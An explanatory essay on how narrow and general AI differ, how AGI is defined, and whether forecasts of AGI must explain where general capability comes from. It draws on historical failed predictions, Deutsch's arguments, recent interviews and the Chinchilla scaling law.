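# From Narrow AI to General AI: Must a Forecast Explain Where the Capability Comes From?

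## What separates narrow AI from general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people do by thinking, such as translating a sentence or choosing a chess move. Researchers commonly sort these systems by the range of tasks they can do. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine, is competent at one task or a fixed set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks that nobody built it for. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the differences between proposed definitions matter, but most are close to this one.

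The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could take over nearly any operation that needs human intelligence. The people who made the term popular didn't know his paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel says that he launched the term himself by making it the book's title, after discussions with Legg and other contributors. He gives "narrow AI" as its traditional opposite and offers a practical test, which is that a human typically has to reprogram a narrow system if its task or setting changes a little.

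### Having skills and acquiring them

"General" has two meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. A system can be general because it already has many skills, or because it can learn the ones it lacks. Both meanings are among the nine definitions that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Legg and Goertzel described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, while Murray Shanahan (2015) wanted one that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. François Chollet argued in a 2019 paper, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason, so a system could be general in the first sense but not the second.

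Suppose somebody gives a chess engine, a large language model (LLM) and a person a board game invented last week, with new pieces and rules. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and take actions.

Stockfish, a chess engine that beats every human player, can't play a different game unless a programmer replaces its move rules and its way of scoring positions, because both are specific to chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero is harder to classify, because one training procedure produced very strong play at chess, shogi and Go. But engineers supplied the rules of each game and trained a new player from scratch for it, so each player was narrow even though the training procedure was fairly broad.

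The LLM gets further because it can take the rules as text and, without any reprogramming, usually restate them and propose moves. How well it plays depends on the model and the game, and a model that can write and run code might do best by writing a small search program. Anything it learns while playing stays in its context window, the text the model can take into account at once. The network itself doesn't change, so what it learned is lost when the session ends unless the product saves notes and feeds them back in next time.

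The person probably loses her first few games. By the twentieth she has some habits that work, and a month later she still has most of them, perhaps with a hunch or two that will help with the next unfamiliar game. The LLM is well ahead of her if "general" means having many skills, such as discussing organic chemistry in Portuguese, but she has an advantage if it means acquiring skills and keeping them, because the LLM keeps new skills only temporarily.

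### How developers make a language model

The reason the game doesn't stick lies in how developers build an LLM. The network is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, a program cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs passage after passage through the network. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the usual penalty is

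L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability that the network gave to the third token after seeing the first two. A probability of 0.5 on the right token adds about 0.7 to the penalty, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to specify the skills one by one. But some passages are proofs and others are recipes or court rulings, and a network predicts them better if its weights capture something of how proofs, recipes and rulings go.

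Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which isn't the same as answering a question. So developers train it further, commonly on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a score. The score may come from a second model trained on human ratings or, for mathematics or code, from a program that checks the answer or runs tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Because RL needs a score, it is easiest to apply where success is easy to check.

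After training, developers normally release the model with its weights fixed. During the evening with the board game, the model only processes text, and its weights don't change.

### Definitions that move the target

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues see some merit in this definition because economic value could serve as a yardstick. They also object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system seems to need deployment before it can realise any economic value, so law or custom could keep a fully capable system from counting as AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject economic value as a measure altogether, because the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

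Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose classifying AI systems on a grid of performance and breadth. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill. In 2023, they gave example systems approximate positions on the grid.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
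| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, sits one row above Stockfish. The step from Deep Blue to Stockfish took decades of work on chess programs and stayed entirely within the narrow column. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every such gain as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence.

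The grid can also be used to sort other people's definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues classify that view as Emerging AGI. They place Legg's and Shanahan's definitions at Competent and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, three levels above Emerging. So two people in 2023 could have agreed about everything a model could do and still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived or was a long way off.

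The grid does not include a list of tasks. To earn a level, a system must reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say what share that is, but they think it is very high and probably below 100%. The breadth axis has only two settings, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing.

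Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

The scores for each ability are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning about novel problems, where GPT-4 had scored 0. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 also included no improvement in speed or in retrieving memories precisely.

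Equal weights are an odd way to handle a gap like that. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They write that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Their definition is also stricter than the total may suggest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires parity across the full profile, so the systems tested in 2025 don't meet it.

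The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, compares two questions from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". A machine able to do every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. But wording doesn't explain all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

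These definitions don't specify how a system would come to meet them. Morris and colleagues hold as a principle that AGI should be defined by capabilities, not processes, and Burnell and colleagues also stay neutral about mechanisms. That is sensible for measurement, but it means a forecaster can adopt a precise definition of AGI without saying anything about what would produce it.

### Broad but uneven

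Today's models fit neither label well. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as the lowest grade of general AI. That same month, Goertzel called them narrow. He argued that they don't look narrow because their scope is wider than any individual human mind, taking in a large part of what people have put on the internet. He preferred the term "closed-scope". In his view, such a model can't carry what it has learned into contexts very different from its training material, whereas people keep inventing tasks that nobody had thought of a century earlier.

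Researchers call the resulting profile jagged. Hendrycks and colleagues found that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at particular tasks. They add that strengths can hide weaknesses. For example, developers use very long context windows to make up for missing long-term memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. In their view, these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

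A workaround may still count as learning, since people use notebooks too. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from what surrounds it. On that approach, an LLM that keeps good notes on the board game and plays better next month because of them has shown some learning. They concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also list learning among the faculties that have few good benchmarks, so the second meaning of "general" is harder to settle by testing. The scores of Hendrycks and colleagues date from 2025 and newer models may well do better, so the memory row is the first one to check.

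### Is the distinction a real one?

Some forecasters doubt that "general AIs" form a natural class. People who talk about "the first AGI" assume that programs divide sharply into general and narrow ones, and that somebody will build the first general one on a particular date. If breadth grows gradually and unevenly, there may be no such date. Goertzel accepts fuzzy borders, noting that biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. His view seems right for research, but it works less well for forecasting, because a dated forecast needs an event that will either have happened by then or not. One solution is to drop the label and forecast something checkable, such as a specified score on a specified set of tasks.

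Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made a more radical objection in December 2025. He said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", The Decoder reported. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he thinks is specialised and only appears general. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to a later article in The Decoder, Hassabis argues that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which could handle any problem. Brains can't do that, but Hassabis holds that they are still extremely general.

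They disagree less than their tone suggests. Goertzel, who did as much as anyone to popularise the term AGI, had already granted that no real system has unlimited generality and that human minds mix broad abilities with specialised ones. If so, LeCun is right that people are specialised to some degree, but that doesn't make the word "general" meaningless. A person who can learn the new board game has a breadth that Stockfish lacks, even if some problems are beyond any person. LeCun's better point may be that human ability is an arbitrary target. He has since proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which emphasises acquiring skills over having them.

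People's positions in the dispute over the word also don't closely match their views about timing. Hassabis, who defends the concept, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Later that year, around Google's I/O conference, The Decoder reported that he thought AGI was possible within five years.

Forecasts depend more on whether the difference between narrow and general AI is one of degree or of kind. Goertzel uses the term "core AGI hypothesis" for the claim that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building narrower ones. He says that most of the older AGI research community worked from some version of this hypothesis, but that AI researchers as a whole are far from agreeing on it. If it is true, a long record of success with narrow systems is little evidence of when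 a general one will appear. If it is false, the record is stronger evidence, though a forecaster would still have to show that systems are gaining breadth and learning ability, not just getting better at narrow tasks.

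## Why should a forecast say where general capability comes from?

Doubts about reading too much into early AI successes go back to the first work on machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first conference on machine translation at MIT in 1952. He recalled in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) that researchers already had a crude scheme that partly worked. They replaced each Russian word with one or more English words from a dictionary, and a reader who knew the science could usually understand the result with enough effort.

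Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues came to think a working system was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. He later spoke of a general "fallacy of the first step". According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), his point was that going from no ability to poor ability usually takes much less than going from poor ability to competence. This is presumably partly because people solve the easy problems first, so early pace is a bad guide to later pace.

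Bar-Hillel's example in a 1967 talk was a chess program that plays the first six or seven moves well but may be unable to play the rest of the game. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same audience that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had a program as good as a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to be wrong, and later went to MIT to play the program. It replied within a second or so, always by the book, until he made a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program then ran for a minute and a half and made a terrible move.

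### From one task to all of them

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all had an early success, become optimistic and then run into difficulties they hadn't expected. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

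Dreyfus blamed the assumption that all intelligent behaviour lies on one continuum. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had stated it in a 1963 anthology. They wrote that existing programs were at the low end of the continuum, that nobody had shown any insurmountable hurdle along it, and that researchers should therefore keep working toward human-level intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their paragraph as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist who has extracted quicksilver from dirt and sees no proof that he cannot make gold. He thought success in areas with explicit rules, such as checkers, was little evidence that programs could succeed in areas where meaning depends on context, such as conversation. AI researchers objected, and Papert (1968) replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

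Bar-Hillel warned against inferring that a machine that does a task badly will soon do it well, while Dreyfus warned against inferring that a machine that does some tasks well is on its way to doing all of them.

Bar-Hillel's point has held up as a warning about dates, but not as a claim about what machines can ever do. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1962 Bar-Hillel wrote that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach that of qualified human translators". His reason was that translators use background knowledge to resolve ambiguities, and he thought that computers could not conceivably have any counterpart to this knowledge. A physicist who reads "slow neutrons and protons", for example, knows whether the protons are slow too. For a long time Bar-Hillel looked right, and Macklovitch (1996) titled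 a paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*.

"Never" looks wrong today, because neural networks that learn from large amounts of text have taken over machine translation and routinely resolve many such ambiguities. Bar-Hillel identified a real obstacle, but in the same article he treated the use of learning machines for translation, which turned out to be the way past it, as premature speculation.

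Dreyfus has a similar problem, because he expected digital computers to fail completely at understanding natural language in context and at recognising varied and distorted patterns. He thought progress there would need an entirely different kind of computer, but neural networks running on digital computers now do a good deal of both. He was more accurate about the method of his day, in which programmers wrote out the rules of thought by hand. His broader claim, that narrow successes don't show that general intelligence is near, doesn't depend on his predictions about particular tasks.

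### Mitchell and the early forecasts

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took up that broader claim in the era of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence are on a continuum. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson in similar terms, and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell cites Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

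She also collects early forecasts. The table gives them together with Simon's chess prediction, which comes from Dreyfus.

| Year | Forecaster | What was to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| 1958 | US Navy, as reported in the New York Times | A successor to the perceptron walks, talks, sees, writes, reproduces itself and is conscious | No date |
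| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Claude Shannon | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971 to 1976 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problems of creating AI are substantially solved | Within a generation |

The dated forecasts all missed, even though Simon had a fairly specific mechanism in mind, so the lack of a mechanism doesn't fully explain why they failed. He thought that people solve problems by heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the possibilities they have to search, and that programs could do the same. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw wrote that meeting the forecasts would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Newell and Simon later proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a digital computer, has everything that general intelligent action requires.

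The perceptron complicates the lesson in another way, because it shows that a forecaster can be right that something is progress and still have no idea how much further there is to go. Frank Rosenblatt's machine was a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, and Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that it could solve only very limited kinds of problem. If deep networks do lead to AGI, the perceptron will have been a real first step, but nobody in 1958 could have told from it that ChatGPT was more than sixty years away.

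Mitchell's other fallacies help to explain why capable people misjudge the distance to general AI. One is to assume that the same tasks are hard for machines as for people. Machines mastered Go before they could walk down a crowded pavement, so a win at Go impresses people more than it should. Another is what Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A programmer who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND may convince himself that it understands something. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still persuaded. Mitchell finds the same habit in tests with names like "reading comprehension", which machines can pass by using statistical shortcuts in the data. The last of the four fallacies is to assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain, which would make matching the brain's computing power most of what general AI requires.

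Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to her treatment of GPT-3. The model could often do an unfamiliar task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, an ability called few-shot learning. Ngo thought it misguided to deny that this was a step towards general intelligence. He accepted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he pointed out that the lesson about hard and easy tasks also means that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did.

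His objection is easier to assess with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. Let E be some new result, "near" the hypothesis that AGI is close and "far" the hypothesis that it isn't. Then

odds of near after E = odds of near before E × P(E | near) / P(E | far)

For Deep Blue, the last ratio is probably close to 1. Faster chips and better search would have beaten the world champion at about the same time whether or not anyone was close to AGI, so the odds should barely move. Few-shot learning is different, because picking up a new task from a few examples is part of what separates general systems from narrow ones. We would expect to see it somewhat more often if AGI is close, but how much more is a judgement the formula can't supply.

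Ngo is right that a forecaster can count some advances and not others, because the fallacy, as Dreyfus defined it, is to count every improvement as progress, "no matter how trivial". But Ngo's reply doesn't answer Mitchell's main complaint. What a model learns this way is still temporary, and calling it a step doesn't show how many steps remain.

### Deutsch's stronger claim

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, goes further than Mitchell even though he is sure that AGI is possible. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that the known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in any level of detail. Since a brain is a physical object, he concludes that some program would do whatever a brain does.

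That is a weak kind of existence, since every unwritten novel also exists as some sequence of letters. Deutsch knows this. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published as Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he agreed that a universal computer has almost no built-in knowledge. For him the real problem is "creating the knowledge to write the program". Pinker doubted that anyone should want such a program, because specialised systems are much more efficient.

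Deutsch argues that people's general capability comes from their ability to create new explanations, which he doesn't think is a larger version of anything existing programs do. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he uses chess engines to explain why existing programs are different. Every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. A person playing chess can decide halfway through to aim for the most interesting position instead of a win, or can invent another game, whereas an engine plays well because its designers have excluded such thoughts.

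Deutsch infers that no number of predetermined functions will make an AI general. He also thinks that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. They can't check a program's output against an explanation that nobody has thought of yet, and in his view people change their objectives as part of thinking. He concludes that nobody can program an AGI until somebody understands how minds create explanations, which he considers mainly a problem for philosophy. In 2012 he wrote that AGI research had made no progress at all in six decades.

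Deutsch doesn't give a date for general AI. He points out that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that only one idea is missing, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". That idea could come next year or not for centuries.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The concession is important because if developers built GPT-8 by the methods he says they must abandon, and it passed,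 he would have to give up the claim that understanding comes first.

### Forecasts with the middle left out

Critics who want forecasts to explain where general capability will come from can cite an interview that Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025. Sutskever forecast AI that learns like a human, and then becomes superhuman, in five to twenty years. He also said that such systems don't exist, "that we don't know how to build" them, and that AI had returned to an age of research.

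Patel asked how a machine might learn the way a teenager learns to drive, without a teacher scoring each attempt. Sutskever answered that the teenager has a value function, a running sense of how well things are going long before the drive ends. Value functions are already standard in reinforcement learning, but Sutskever didn't explain how a machine would acquire one as good as a teenager's. When Patel pressed him on what would have to change in training, he said he had many opinions but that companies don't discuss all their ideas freely.

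He may well have a good idea and a good reason to keep it secret. But a secret mechanism can only support his own confidence. Everyone else has only his reputation and a range of dates whose basis they can't check.

Oscar Davies, who writes about AI and the philosophy of mind, has criticised the interview on these grounds. His *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* makes the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. They write that superintelligent AI "will predictably be developed at some point", but they also describe humanity's knowledge of how intelligence works as dismal. Davies asks how they can be so sure of the outcome.

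They give several answers, all of which Davies quotes. Developers grow modern AI by training it, so they can produce intelligence without understanding it. Researchers are good at overcoming obstacles. AI systems may become able to help build better ones (discussed in a later section). There may also be a "missing piece" that some laboratory will stumble on. Davies regards these answers as evasions. He is right about the missing piece, since nobody can estimate how long it takes to find something they can't describe. But their first answer is better than he allows, because it identifies training as the process that is supposed to produce the capability.

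Part of Davies's case rests on a poor account of how language models work. He says that they count how often items appear near each other and reproduce the most frequent combinations, and that there's no mystery about what AI does because people wrote the program. But most paragraphs have never been written before, so a table of counts would give them zero, while a trained network still gives them sensible probabilities. People wrote the training program, but the training process set the weights, and someone can know the arithmetic without knowing which abilities it produces. Davies can fairly say that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that training leads to innovation, but his description of language models doesn't rule it out.

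A reader objected that he was attacking a straw man, because the book is about what happens *if* someone builds superhuman AI. Another answered that its authors want an aggressive global moratorium, which makes sense only if AGI is likely and fairly close. Both have a point, because a conditional claim needs no forecast, but a call to stop now needs some probability that superhuman AI would otherwise arrive. That probability may not need to be high. If the danger is extinction, plenty of people would support drastic measures at ten per cent.

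### Three versions of the argument

These critics all want to know where general capability will come from, but they want different things from the answer. Their demand can take a weak, a moderate or a strong form.

The strong version requires an engineering theory:

1. People can't build general intelligence without a theory of how it works.
2. Nobody has such a theory.
3. So no forecast that people will build AGI deserves any weight until somebody has one.

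The moderate version applies only to forecasts with dates:

1. A date for AGI is an estimate of how long the remaining work will take.
2. Nobody can make that estimate without naming the obstacles that remain and some plausible route past each.
3. So a dated forecast that doesn't name them deserves no weight.

The weak version is comparative:

1. A forecaster who states a mechanism gives other people something to check before the date arrives.
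2. A forecast that has passed such checks has more support than one that never faced any.
3. So, other things being equal, a forecast with a mechanism deserves more confidence than one without.

Deutsch holds something close to the strong version, and Davies often writes as if he does. Mitchell's paper supports the moderate version more than the strong one. She wants a science of intelligence, but in 2021 she left open whether more layers and more data would be enough.

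### Does anyone need a theory first?

Evolution is a counterexample to the strong version. It produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without any theory of intelligence. Farmers did something similar on a small scale when they bred good sheepdogs centuries before anyone knew about genes. They understood a process that would change dogs in the direction they wanted, and they didn't need a theory of what makes a dog good with sheep.

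Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting anywhere, and he asks whether people could make AGI evolve from ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. He objects that the experiment would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to run it without causing vast suffering, but he doesn't say it would fail. If it might succeed, then understanding how minds create explanations isn't strictly necessary for producing a mind.

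Deutsch's own history of the human mind makes his position harder to defend. He argues that our ancestors gained almost nothing from innovation, because for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone innovated. Selection instead favoured people who could preserve cultural knowledge by imitating their elders, and imitating something complicated requires guessing what it's for. If the capacity to create new explanations arose in a process that rewarded faithful copying, it is hard to see why a training process with a narrow objective could never produce a mind with wider ones. The two processes may differ in ways that matter. For instance, text prediction may reward copying without the guesswork. But Deutsch would need to argue for such a difference, and the general point that training has fixed objectives doesn't establish it.

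Deep learning is a less exotic counterexample. Mitchell credits it with the major advances of the 2010s, including speech recognition, machine translation and protein folding, but adds that researchers still don't fully understand why the networks fail. Engineers produced these abilities without a full explanation of them. In 1977 Terry Winograd, an AI researcher she quotes, compared AI to alchemy, as Dreyfus had, but in a friendlier spirit. The alchemists had no satisfactory theory, but their practical experience supplied the data from which others developed chemistry.

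The strong version fails because its first premise is false. But the counterexamples have limits. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and more animals than any laboratory could match, to get from the first nervous systems to people. It may also have depended on great luck. Anyone asking how often evolution produces intelligence must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so our existence is weak evidence about the answer. Deep learning's clearest successes have been at tasks where someone could score the output. Deutsch's doubt about objectives that nobody can score is still reasonable, though it no longer amounts to a proof.

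Forecasting when something will arrive can require understanding that building it doesn't. Evolution produced people, but an observer watching apes several million years ago, with no idea what to look for, couldn't have said when they would start doing physics. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right that nobody needs to understand intelligence to grow it, and still have no grounds for predicting when general AI will arrive.

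### Dates and obstacles

The moderate version is harder to dismiss. Sutskever, for example, gives a range of five to twenty years. He must have some reason for thinking that two years is too short and fifty too long, and that reason probably lies in his view of what remains to be done. He names one obstacle, that machines don't learn as people do, but doesn't disclose how he expects it to be overcome. Others have listed more obstacles, including Bouchard, a critic of near-term forecasts, whose list is discussed in a later section.

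But naming obstacles is less useful than it might seem for predicting when general AI will arrive. Bar-Hillel named one correctly and concluded that nobody would ever get past it. Dreyfus named several, and digital computers got past more of them than he thought possible. Researchers also tend to find the worst obstacles only after they've dealt with the easier ones, which was Bar-Hillel's complaint. So a list drawn up in advance is likely to be incomplete, and a forecaster who adds up the time needed for each item will tend to predict too early a date. But a single method may remove several obstacles at once, which would make the predicted date too late.

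The premise that nobody can estimate the time without such a list is also too strong, because people often estimate durations from how long comparable projects took or how fast some measure has been moving. The next section is about whether that works for AGI. If it works at all, a dated forecast could deserve some weight without naming any obstacles.

It is reasonable to expect forecasters to explain more when they give a narrower range of dates, and to give a very wide range when they can't describe a route to general capability. The same standard applies to critics who say "not for fifty years" and to people who say "within ten". Not knowing the route is a reason to be unsure about the date, including whether it might be soon. Deutsch is consistent on this, since he sees no sign of AGI at present but allows that it might be one idea away.

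### What a mechanism adds

The weak version is the most plausible of the three, but even it can mislead, because a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one. Suppose that a forecaster expects AGI by 2040 through four separate advances, and gives each a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time, independently of the others. The chance that all four arrive is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. And whatever the numbers are,

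P(AGI by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040 by this route) + P(AGI by 2040 by some other route)

so the plain forecast can never be less probable than the detailed one. Adding a mechanism to a forecast makes it a bolder claim. The extra confidence has to come from evidence that the mechanism is working.

This is why Simon's case counts against a careless reading of the weak version. He could say where general ability would come from, and he was more wrong than someone who had simply guessed a century. But his mechanism also gave people something to check, which a bare guess wouldn't have done. If heuristics were most of human problem solving, a chess program built on them should have improved steadily with a few more years of work, and the same techniques should have carried over to other kinds of task. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that the chess program hadn't improved in five years. If anyone had agreed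 beforehand that losing to a ten-year-old counted against Simon's forecast, it would have looked shaky as early as October 1960, when the program lost to one.

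## Can a trend line stand in for a mechanism?

People in England had a tide table for London Bridge in the thirteenth century, some four hundred years before Newton explained the tides. They could extend the pattern in their records without knowing what caused the tides, because the causes would be the same next month as last month. Many AGI forecasts work similarly. The forecaster picks something measurable, fits a line to its past values, and extends the line to a threshold to get a date.

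Forecasting general AI from a trend line assumes that the trend will continue and that reaching a certain threshold on it amounts to having general ability. Much of the public argument is about the first assumption, but the second is usually weaker.

Surveys and prediction markets can produce forecasts without a trend line. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AGI date on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Anyone who relies on that median assumes that the participants have good reasons, but can't tell from it what those reasons are. None of the participants can have a track record on AGI, and one review of past predictions, based on limited data, found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction.

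### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known trend in AI concerns the penalty that a language model pays for predicting text badly. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that this penalty falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

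L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the average penalty per token after pretraining. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trained on.
- E is the penalty that even an ideal predictor would pay, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether "She ordered a" continues with "coffee" or "taxi".
- A / N^α is the extra penalty for having a limited number of weights. It shrinks as the network grows.
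- B / D^β is the extra penalty for having trained on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the amount grows.

A and B set the size of the two shortfalls, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the original values fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and the paper had rounded the numbers too far. The corrected formula is roughly

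L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Hoffmann's team built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974, for these values. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need about a hundred times the computation and would score about 1.886. Equivalently, the typical probability assigned to the right next token would rise from about 13.9 to 15.2 per cent.

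That is a precise prediction about error on text, but the formula doesn't predict performance in chess, law or planning, and no value of L corresponds to AGI. Even the estimate of E is less certain than it looks. The correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, and that change of 0.13 is larger than the entire predicted reduction in error from that hundredfold increase in computation.

The formula has had one impressive success. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fits to predict that DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, was too large for the amount of text it had trained on. Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text with about the same computation, and it predicted text better than Gopher. It also averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points higher.

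The results for individual subjects were less orderly. Chinchilla scored 67 per cent in conceptual physics, against Gopher's 49, but 32 per cent in college mathematics, against Gopher's 37, and it did slightly worse in formal logic. Some of this may be noise, since the tests are short and guessing gives 25 per cent. But nobody could have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve.

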